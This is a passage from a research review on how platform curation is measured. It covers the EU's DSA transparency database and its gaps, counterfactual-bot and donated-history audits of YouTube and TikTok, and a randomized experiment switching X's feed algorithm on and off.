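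Pooling also distorts trends. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) counted 439 million statements from the same eight social platforms between September 2023 and January 2024, of which TikTok had filed 54%. By late 2025, TikTok's share was 27%. If TikTok had automated 91% of its decisions in both periods and the other platforms none, the pooled share of automated decisions would have fallen from 49% to 24% without any platform changing how it moderates.

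### What "partially automated" can hide

A moderator might judge one picture, and software might then remove ten thousand copies of it. Alternatively, software might judge every picture and give a person two seconds to press "confirm". Both could reasonably count as partially automated, though the person has far more influence in the first case. The form has no field for how long anyone spent on a decision. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define the three options more explicitly, because platforms interpret them differently.

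At Pinterest, 99% of statements combine manual detection with a partially automated decision. That would fit the first arrangement, but the labels aren't enough to confirm it. If these decisions counted as automated, the pooled share for the five platforms would rise from 27% to at least 56%.

Meta's labels are also hard to interpret. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their own transparency reports, yet they labelled none of their statements in the EU database as fully automated. For Facebook, the two sources roughly agree if partially automated decisions count as automated. Meta may therefore be labelling as "partially automated" many decisions that it counts in its report as made by software alone.

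These habits make it harder to tell from the database whether platforms are replacing human reviewers with software. At TikTok, most of the recorded decisions are already fully automated. At Meta, a large shift could go unnoticed as long as the company kept choosing the middle option. Staff numbers are not a reliable substitute. In 2023 TikTok reported 5,827 moderators, the most of the eight platforms, although it also relied heavily on automation. Papaevangelou and Votta suggest that it may use software for most cases and people for the difficult ones. Researchers could also look for such a shift in the companies' 2026 risk assessments and audits, which Scott and Jahangir describe collecting in a searchable library (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

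The database can't be used to calculate an override rate either, because platforms file a statement only when they restrict something. If software flags 100 posts and a moderator clears 40 of them, the database receives 60 statements, all from cases where the moderator agreed with the software. It has no record of the 40 disagreements, which an index like Sahoo's would need.

Reversals are a partial measure of how often moderation decisions are wrong. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. That is less than 0.5% of the 10.7 billion statements on the search page in April 2025, which covered only six months, so the rate over two years was probably lower. But a low rate is weak evidence that the decisions were right, because many people never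 challenge a removal, and a shop that delists millions of products may rarely hear from the sellers. The total also doesn't separate reversals of automated decisions from reversals of human ones.

### Mismatches with the platforms' own reports

Researchers found problems with the database soon after it opened. In *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million statements that the eight social platforms filed in the first 100 days and found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent. X's filings had the most inconsistencies. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements from 15 platforms and warned that companies could use their filings mainly to appear compliant.

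*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the months around the June 2024 European elections. The platforms' reported moderation hardly changed, even though several had described special election measures in their risk reports. Tessa and colleagues could not tell whether the measures made little difference or the form was too crude to record them.

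The most direct way to check the database is to compare it with the transparency reports that the same companies publish twice a year. The two columns in the table should match, because both cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Database (millions) | Own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
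| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

In total, the reports contain 169 million more actions than the database. TikTok accounts for just over half of the difference, which makes its fully automated share of 91% less certain. That share would be about 60% if people made all of the roughly 90 million missing decisions, and 94% if software made them all. TikTok's report and its statements show similar levels of automation overall, so the higher end is more likely.

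YouTube's entries could easily mislead someone interested in culture, because about 94% of its statements concern advertisements and its decisions about users' videos and comments are almost entirely missing. Even for advertisements, where the two totals nearly match, the automated shares do not. Trujillo and colleagues measured a gap of 1.5 using Cohen's h, a statistic that runs from 0 for equal proportions to about 3.14 for the greatest possible difference. A value of 1.5 means the two shares differ by between 46 and 68 percentage points.

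X's statements are the least plausible. The company files them only for illegal content, and nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements are about "synthetic media", although the platform is best known for short written posts. According to almost every statement, X made the decision without automation and on the day the content appeared. X's transparency report is among the best of the eight, so Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the report and the statements.

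Papaevangelou and Votta found that 99% of decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Most decisions rest on a platform's own terms, which usually apply everywhere, so such uniform data aren't necessarily suspicious, even in a region with many languages and legal systems. The missing language data are more troubling, because without them researchers can't check whether software makes more mistakes in Latvian than in English. None of the eight platforms recorded the language of the content it had moderated, and the law does not require them to.

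### The 2025 reporting rules

The European Commission tried to fix some of these problems with new rules that apply from 1 July 2025. Platforms must now use a standard template for their transparency reports, and the database uses matching categories. The Commission expects this to make large-scale consistency checks possible. The changes made the comparison in the table easier, but the main finding was that the two sources still differed widely.

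The template also requires measures of how well automated moderation works, broken down by language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. The overall scores are difficult to interpret. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a recall (the share of violations the system detects) of 52%. Both can be true after rounding, because if violations are rare, a system can miss half of them and still classify nearly all content correctly. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure means that its software finds only about one in 670 violations in users' content, so YouTube may have calculated recall differently from the others.

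The new categories complicate comparisons over time. For example, "scope of platform service" became part of "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is now the most common category in the database. The Commission also removes the daily files from its download page after 18 months and keeps only summary statistics on its public dashboard, for five years. In December 2026, anyone repeating the early audits would need a saved copy of the data.

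On 2 December 2026 the European Commission met with large platforms, search engines and national regulators to discuss data quality and the inconsistencies between the two sources. The participants committed to publishing the most accurate data possible, according to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Ranking, hidden demotion and lost reach

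Even an accurate database would omit most curation. Platforms must file a statement when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. If a model places the musician's clip 400th in Marta's feed because it predicts she will scroll past, the platform files no statement, because the clip has broken no rule.

TikTok has 178 million monthly users in the EU. If each saw only 100 videos a month, TikTok would fill almost 18 billion places in their feeds. It filed about 28 million statements a month in late 2025, or roughly one for every 600 of those places. This comparison understates the role of ranking because it leaves out the videos that the system considered but did not show. However, ranking a video low for one user affects only that user, while removing it affects everyone who might have watched it.

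Demotion falls between ranking and removal. The form lists it as a restriction, so a platform that demotes the clip for breaking a rule has to declare it. But if the company treats the demotion as an ordinary ranking adjustment, it can leave it undeclared, and nobody could detect the omission by examining the database. The form also has no separate field for how strong a demotion is, although that strength mattered a great deal in the simulation described earlier.

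The form also doesn't record how many people had seen an item or would otherwise have seen it. A spam comment with no readers and a video on its way to ten million views each produce one statement. More than three-quarters of Meta's statements concern accounts, so a single entry may cover everything someone has ever posted. A restriction may also come after most of a video's eventual viewers have already watched it. Papaevangelou and Votta found that YouTube's median delay before a restriction sometimes exceeded 100 days, with much longer delays when humans reviewed the content.

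Platforms could add the number of views before each restriction, since they already count them. They would have to estimate how many views a removal prevented, but they are well placed to do so because they predict what each user will watch next.

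## YouTube and TikTok: test accounts that separate user choice from recommendation

Counting the views that come from recommendations doesn't measure how much recommendations change what people watch. Suppose Marta subscribes to a chess channel on YouTube, and YouTube puts the channel's new video at the top of her homepage, where she clicks on it. The count would include this view, although she would probably have found the video within a day anyway.

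A company can measure the change with a holdback, as Spotify did for songs. Outside researchers can't withhold recommendations from YouTube or TikTok users, so they have built test accounts that behave identically up to a certain point and then differ in one respect. They have also recorded volunteers' browsing and collected donated viewing histories.

### Following recommendations without a comparison

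Many early audits of YouTube started from a chosen video and followed the recommendations from there. In *Systematic review* (2022), Yesilada and Lewandowsky found that most such studies did not account for personalisation. Some newer audits exclude it deliberately. For *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025), Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal collected recommendations while logged out and with an empty browsing history. This method shows what YouTube recommends to someone it has no data on, but not what it recommends to a user with a viewing history.

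In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, researchers first gave test accounts a political history, then had them follow a trail of recommendations. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the recommended videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing ones. These changes are small, but even a large one would not have shown that YouTube was responsible, because a real viewer with the same history might have moved further on her own.

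### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) added the missing comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which the audience-measurement company Nielsen collected between October 2021 and December 2022. They extracted histories of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from these records and chose 125 histories for the main experiment. Of these, 32 belonged to people who watched almost exclusively centrist news, and 93 to people who watched a lot of far-right content. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full set, so a random sample would have contained very few.

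For each history, the experiment worked as follows:

1. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
2. One of them, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
3. The other three stopped copying the person. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
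4. The researchers scored the political slant of the videos that each bot watched in the second half, and subtracted the score of each recommendation-following bot from the control's.

Suppose the control's videos average 0.20 on this scale and those of the bot that follows the top recommendation average 0.08. The gap of 0.12 means the real person watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have provided. A negative gap would mean the recommendations were more partisan than the person's own choices. YouTube recommends different videos to identical accounts, so the team repeated the experiment between two and three times per history on average, for a total of 1,304 runs of 120 videos each.

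The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. Ten more far-right videos among the first 60 widened it by 0.02 to 0.03, roughly a third of the standard deviation of the slant scores. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate, followed by the top video in the sidebar and then the rest of the sidebar. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

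These are average effects. The statistical model behind them explains only 3 to 7% of the variation, so it would poorly predict what YouTube offers any one person. The team also compared the videos' popularity and found no consistent effect of the recommender. For music and entertainment, this result may matter more than the one about politics.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, but their experiment shows only what happens when a user stops choosing and lets YouTube pick every video. It doesn't show what the user would watch if YouTube recommended nothing. The control account copies the viewing of a real person who could also click on recommendations, so some of the videos attributed to that person's preferences may have come from the recommender.

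Dilution could also explain part of the moderating effect. YouTube has far more videos about cooking, football and music than about far-right politics, so a bot that picked videos at random would look moderate compared with a far-right viewer. A fifth bot that watched whatever was popular, like one of the baselines in the Netflix study, would show how much of the effect comes from personalised recommendation.

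The bots also watched at an unrealistic pace, fitting what could be several months of viewing into two or three days and watching each video for half as long as the real person had. They followed a fixed rule, whereas real viewers choose among recommendations. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments in which people did choose. Participants watched or skipped a video, picked the next from four options, and could watch up to five in a session. For some participants, three of the four options shared the political slant of the last video, while others got two from each side. The mix of recommendations had little effect on participants' political attitudes, at least after one short session.

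A second experiment by Hosseinmardi's team tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond to a change in viewing. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar resembled that of someone who had always been a centrist viewer, regardless of how long the earlier history was. The homepage became neutral on average after a similar number, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90 and adjusted more slowly after the longer history. The experiment measures how much control people have over their recommendations through what they watch.

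### Browser panels and the page before each view

Researchers can also look at where real viewers came from. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used desktop browsing records from 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. For each video from a political channel, the researchers identified the page the person had visited immediately before. The table gives the results for three of their six categories.

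| Page before the video | Left-wing channels | Centrist channels | Far-right channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 40% | 32% | 36% |
| YouTube homepage | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Search, on or off YouTube | 10% | 14% | 6% |
| A channel's or user's page | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| A website outside YouTube | 34% | 40% | 41% |
| Other YouTube pages | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The first two rows contain most of the views that could have come from recommendations. Together they account for 51% of views for left-wing channels, 41% for centrist ones and 44% for far-right ones. These totals could be too high, because someone who goes from one video to another may have clicked a link in the description instead of a recommendation. They could also be too low, because people keep several tabs open, and a video that YouTube started automatically in a background tab may be recorded as coming from a news site.

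All three totals are well below YouTube's 2018 figure of 70%, but that figure is a share of watch time for all videos, while the panel counts views of political videos on desktop computers. Excluding phones probably makes a large difference too. In a separate panel, about 40% of mobile users visited YouTube at least once a month, compared with 20% of desktop users.

The panel also records the order of videos within a session. Far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on, which is evidence against recommendations steadily pulling people towards the far right. They were also no more common in long sessions than in short ones. But 80% of sessions contained only one video, so the recommender had little opportunity to steer people from one video to the next.

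Browsing records leave out the recommendations that people ignored. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded them with a browser extension that saved each YouTube page as the participant saw it, including the recommendations beside the video. They collected data from 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Experts had labelled some channels "extremist", such as those of white supremacists, and others "alternative", such as Joe Rogan's.

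The team then counted how often recommendations led people towards such channels, under progressively stricter definitions:

| What counts as being led there by a recommendation | Share of video visits |
|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% |
| It was also a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% |
| The person also didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% |
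| The person also didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% |

The first figure is about seventeen times the last. Most of the recommendations in the first row went to people who already watched or subscribed to similar channels. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel received 53% of all recommendations for such channels and made 67% of the clicks on them.

Excluding subscribers removes views that people would probably have chosen anyway, but it can also hide the influence of earlier recommendations. Someone may have subscribed in 2018 because YouTube kept recommending the channel, just as a Deezer user may have first heard a saved song in an automatic mix. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, before their study began, and they describe their counts as a lower bound. Rare events can also affect many people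 on a service as large as YouTube, and 3% of participants had at least one visit that met the strictest definition.

### Donated TikTok histories

TikTok's For You feed needs a different approach. People decide whether to watch, skip or like a video, but the algorithm picks the next one, so the algorithmic share of the feed is close to 100% for everyone. However, the share of the feed that reflects a person's past behaviour can vary.

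In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) estimated this using data that 347 people had requested from TikTok under European privacy law and donated. The researchers examined the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 people who had at least that many. They sorted these into "exploit" videos, where TikTok appears to use what it already knows about the person, and "explore" videos, where it tries something else.

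A video counted as "exploit" if it met any of seven conditions. For example, it might share a hashtag or a creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end. Slightly more than half of the videos met at least one condition.

Some of these matches are coincidences, because popular hashtags appear on many unrelated videos. To measure how many, the researchers randomly shuffled videos between users' feeds, keeping each video at its original position. The shuffled feeds were not personalised to anyone, yet about 20% of their videos still counted as exploit. Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok draws on people's interests in 30 to 50% of the videos it shows them. The upper figure includes every match, and the lower one subtracts the 20% that matched by chance.

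Subtracting the full 20% removes too much, because chance matches inflate the result only among videos that were not personalised. If p is the personalised share and a fifth of the remaining videos match by chance, then p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 37.5%. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that every personalised video met one of the seven conditions.

That assumption is doubtful. TikTok could learn that Marta likes slow, quiet videos even if no hashtag identifies them, so the method may miss some personalisation. It can also count a hit as personalised when TikTok shows it to nearly everyone, including people who have liked something similar. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* uses a different counterfactual to check whether the Republican skew in its test accounts' feeds simply reflected how much engagement Republican videos attracted.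 It predicts what the accounts would have seen if recommendations depended only on public metrics such as plays, likes and followers.

The algorithm picked all the videos, whether or not they matched something from the person's past, so the 30 to 50% isn't the share of the feed that users control. A match shows that a video resembles something the person saw or did before, but not that the person wanted to see more of it.

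Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the quarter of users with the most exploit videos to the quarter with the fewest. The top quarter liked 14% of the videos they saw, and the bottom quarter liked 3%. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% of the top quarter's feeds and 2% of the bottom quarter's. The researchers infer that likes and follows mainly drive personalisation, but this inference is partly circular because several of the seven conditions depend on likes and follows. Someone who never uses either therefore has fewer ways to receive an exploit video.

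### Web browsers and phones

Test accounts avoid this circularity because researchers decide what each account does. However, most researchers have run their accounts on TikTok's website, though about two-thirds of the platform's traffic comes from mobile devices. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated some earlier audits in January and February 2025 and found that this mismatch can cause considerable problems.

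Earlier researchers had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in the new tests, watching videos for longer had the strongest effect. TikTok could have changed its algorithm, or its recommender may never have received the likes and follows that the researchers were trying to test. When the team requested the test accounts' data from TikTok, the watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The data had the same gaps for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website.

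The results also depended on the measure. By a strict comparison of hashtags, feeds in different countries generally had almost nothing in common. By a looser one, accounts abroad were about 65% similar to American accounts, which were 80 to 90% similar to one another. Feeds also varied randomly. Two new accounts that behaved identically in the same country were on average only 10% similar by the strict measure, down from 35% in the earlier audit. With this much variation, a difference between two accounts' feeds is weak evidence that the accounts' behaviour caused it.

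### Duplicated accounts on TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) dealt with several of these problems by using the mobile app and copying accounts. *AutoLike* (2025) had also used TikTok's Android app, training software to steer a feed towards a chosen topic and mood, such as sad videos about mental health. Kaplan's team wanted to know whether users could steer the feed away from a topic.

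To copy an account, the researchers recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok as the account watched and skipped videos. They altered the data to look as though it came from a new account and sent it to TikTok again. The new account acquired the same viewing history without playing any videos. In a check with cooking videos, the feeds of four copies and the original were statistically indistinguishable, and all had far more cooking videos than the feeds of new accounts without that history. The researchers could then treat the copies differently and compare the results.

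The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Every run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. In the For You feed, it then watched every video on the topic to the end and skipped the others.
2. The researchers made four copies. Two skipped every video, and two watched the videos on the topic but then marked each one "Not Interested".
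3. One account from each pair carried on as before. The other went back to watching the topic.

TikTok's recommendations quickly shifted toward the topics. By the end of the first phase, cooking made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that had skipped everything. Sports betting reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, compared with 1.5% each without training.

A preliminary test on cooking videos gives the clearest comparison of skipping and pressing "Not Interested." Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. Skipping them cut this share to 16%, and pressing "Not Interested" cut it to 4.75%, which was not significantly different from the share for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. The button may be even more effective than this suggests, because the accounts watched each video before pressing it, and TikTok normally treats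 watching as a sign that the user wants more.

The main runs were less consistent:

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
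| Total | 10 of 15 runs | 11 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |

In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well as the button. A topic counted as having returned if the account that resumed watching it saw significantly more of it than the copy that was still objecting. With only 200 videos per account, this test could miss a modest return. If the objecting copy saw 10 cooking videos, the other would have to see at least 25 for the return to count.

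Every account in this part of the test had started watching the topic again, and watched each video to the end, so the returns don't show that TikTok brings a topic back by itself. If someone returns to cooking videos after a break, a feed that offers more of them is arguably doing what she wants. But someone trying to stop gambling may want her earlier decision to count for more than a moment of weakness. To test whether the topic comes back by itself, a further group of copies could stop pressing the button but watch every video for the same length of time. Another group could watch just one betting video, which would be closer to a real lapse.

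Three topics are also too few to say why betting returned less often than cooking. TikTok restricts some gambling content, and it may have fewer betting videos to recommend.

### User control and the algorithmic share

In all of Kaplan's experiments, the algorithm picked every video in the For You feed, so the algorithmic share was 100% for every account. Yet cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for an account that was getting what it watched, and 4.75% for one that had got rid of nearly all cooking videos. If TikTok removed the "Not Interested" button, users would lose a good deal of control, but neither the algorithmic share nor an index like Sahoo's would reflect the loss.

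Researchers could measure this kind of control directly by recording how much a feed changes when a user objects, how much effort that takes and how long the change lasts. Kaplan's preliminary test provides some of these measurements. An account that saw cooking in 4.75% of 200 videos had to press the button nine or ten times. The accounts that only skipped cooking videos skipped about 32 each and still saw more of them than the account that used the button. On YouTube, bots comparably had to watch about 30 videos to change the sidebar, but they had switched to different political content, while Kaplan's accounts showed no new interest. Someone who starts watching gardening videos while rejecting cooking ones might change her TikTok feed faster than any of the test accounts did.

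A control also has to be easy to find. TikTok users reach "Not Interested" through the Share menu or by pressing and holding the video, and Kaplan and colleagues note that many may not know it exists. Suppose the button removes 84% of an unwanted topic, as in the preliminary test, but only one in twenty people who want to avoid a topic find it. Unwanted content would then fall by about 4% across the whole group. A platform could cite the 84% as evidence of user control even though most of these people had none in practice.

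Even people who find the button may feel that it fails, and some TikTok users have told researchers that it doesn't stop unwanted videos. An 84% reduction is consistent with this, since it still leaves nine or ten cooking videos in every 200. That would hardly bother someone bored with recipes, but ten dieting videos could be far too many for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

The button also lets Marta reject cooking, but TikTok decides what replaces it. She would have more control if she could ask for local musicians, or for fewer videos from people she doesn't follow. Kaplan's team did not test TikTok's other tools, such as keyword filters and the option to refresh the whole feed. The paper doesn't give the dates of the experiments, and TikTok can change how its controls work at any time.

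### Test accounts and donated histories

A test account that has one interest and always acts on it can isolate the effect of a button, but it imitates a person poorly. Real users have several interests, change their minds and fall asleep with the app open. Donated histories include this behavior, and they can be much longer than the 600 videos in Kaplan's three phases. For *SILC* (2026), Masood, Kannan and colleagues collected histories from 100 TikTok users around the world, covering 2.65 million different videos between November 2023 and September 2024, an average of at least 26,500 videos per person.

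A donated history is also more complete on TikTok than on YouTube. TikTok plays videos one after another, and users see at least a moment of each before moving on, so the history includes nearly everything the feed showed them. A YouTube history includes the videos people clicked on but not the recommendations they passed over, so Chen and colleagues needed a browser extension.

Masood and colleagues collected their data to reduce the cost of delivering videos, but some of the results bear on shared culture. About 23% of the videos reached more than one of the 100 users, a surprising amount of overlap for such a small and scattered group. Test accounts with invented interests couldn't measure this overlap. In a separate experiment, the team reordered the videos in 44 people's feeds. The participants found the reordered feeds about as engaging as the originals and could not reliably tell which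 was which. People may therefore be unable to report some changes in curation, even when researchers ask them directly.

People who donate their data are not typical users, because they have to hear about the project, request their records and trust strangers with them. Vombatkere's team also dropped the 127 donors with fewer than 1,000 videos, so their estimate leaves out light users. Deleted and private videos leave another gap, and researchers could find descriptions for only 4.1 million of the 4.9 million videos in that data set. A viewing history also can't show what TikTok would have offered if the person had skipped a video instead of watching it.

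Researchers could combine the two methods by loading donated TikTok histories into duplicated accounts. One copy could continue as the donor did, another could skip everything and a third could use "Not Interested". This would bring the realism of the YouTube bots to TikTok's mobile app and cover as many interests as the donors have. But it would take a lot of work and break easily. Repeating the earlier TikTok audits took Mosnar and colleagues about nine person-months, and TikTok banned 20 of their accounts during or after the tests. Kaplan's method depends on undocumented parts of the app, which TikTok could change in any update.

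## X: experiments that switch the ranking algorithm on and off

Test accounts have no opinions, so to learn whether a feed changes anyone's mind, researchers have to change what real people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They didn't need the company's help, because in 2023 X let users choose between two feeds. An algorithm picked and ordered the posts in the "For you" feed, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. The "Following" feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

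### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment, which ran from July to September 2023. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 for using it and returning for the second survey. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

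In the second survey, 85.38% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this only for people who installed a browser extension, of whom 89.15% were on their assigned feed. The extension also saved the first 100 posts that each person would see in either feed. It ran for 784 people before the experiment and 599 after it. The researchers also looked up which accounts 2,387 participants followed, with their permission.

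The recorded posts, which the researchers sorted with a language model, show how the two feeds differed:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

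The largest political change was a drop of more than half in posts from news outlets. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, but this doesn't show that anyone at X intended it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes whatever content is engaging, which happened to be more conservative in this setting.

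The next table gives the average effects of switching, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
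| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) | 0.01 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on changed several political views, but not party loyalties. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, but the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

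Switching the algorithm off had little effect, and a shortage of participants doesn't explain why. That part of the experiment had 3,759 people, about three times as many as the part that switched it on. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the combined measure of political views would have fallen by 0.12. Instead, the estimate was a rise of 0.02, and its reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

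### Why switching off changed so little

The researchers found this asymmetry "very surprising at first", according to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026). They attribute it to the algorithm changing whom people follow. Users who switched it on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological feed. These users would keep seeing posts from those accounts if they later switched the algorithm off.

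The chronological "Following" feeds support this explanation. After seven weeks, posts from conservative accounts made up 24% of these feeds among people who had switched to the algorithm, compared with about 15% among people who had never switched. The interval for this difference is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points, because few participants ran the extension.

Views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, followed a similar pattern. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33% did not view him positively. The figure was 41% both for those who switched to the algorithmic feed and for those who had used it all along, and 40% for those who switched from it to the chronological feed. Seven weeks may have been enough for the views of new users of the algorithm to match those of long-standing users.

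Gauthier and colleagues did not randomly assign people's starting feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for personality. People who seek out the chronological setting may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it. The researchers also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, which would have been the most direct test of whether its effects last.

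### The algorithm's part in a chronological feed

Researchers often use a chronological feed to represent what people would see if they chose for themselves. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users to measure the algorithm's effect "beyond users' own deliberate decisions of who to follow". *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* calculates a baseline from the posts of followed accounts and calls it "neutral". These comparisons are a good way to measure how an algorithm treats the accounts someone follows today, but they don't measure how it influenced her to follow them, much as Deezer's logs don't record how a listener first heard a saved song.

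Suppose Marta joins X and follows 20 accounts she already knows that each post once a day. Two of them post about politics. The "For you" feed then shows her posts from five political activists who each post four times a day, and she follows all five.

| Marta's feed | Posts a day | Political posts | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, before the recommendations | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Chronological, after them | 40 | 22 | 55% |
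| Algorithmic, after them | 40 | 24 | 60% |

A researcher who compared the user's current algorithmic and chronological feeds would conclude that the algorithm raises the share of political posts by five percentage points. Compared with the feed the user first put together, the increase is 50 points. If she now switches the algorithm off, she will hardly notice a difference. Every post in her chronological feed comes from an account she follows, so a researcher who counted posts by access mode would classify the feed as 100% user-chosen, even though half of the posts come from accounts that the algorithm introduced to her.

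The 50 points may overstate the algorithm's influence, because Marta chose whom to follow and an approaching election might have led her to some of the same activists anyway. Random assignment deals with this problem because people who stay on the chronological feed also live through the election. The 60% increase on X is therefore better evidence of the algorithm's influence than a list of accounts it once recommended.

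Even among participants who began on the chronological feed, many had probably used the algorithmic feed before, because it was X's default, so they were not a clean baseline. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning people to a feed when they first join, before they follow anyone. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the study does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

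Algorithms can also shape whom test accounts follow. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) analysed 18 automated accounts that they ran during the 2022 US midterm elections. The political leanings of those whom each test account followed predicted the slant of its feed better than the choice of feed did. This is weak evidence that users matter more than algorithms, because about half of the test accounts had built their networks from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. The others followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted.

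An algorithm that suggests accounts doesn't necessarily narrow what people see. Duskin and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis in which the networks built from Twitter's suggestions were less politically uniform than those built from retweets, and the accounts in them were less likely to share false stories about the election.

Simulated baselines can also include the algorithm's earlier choices. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) had no data on whom users followed, so it counted a user as following an account if she had engaged with it at least once in the previous period. If she had liked an account's post only because the algorithm showed it to her, that account would still appear in her simulated chronological feed.

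### Twitter's users without ranking

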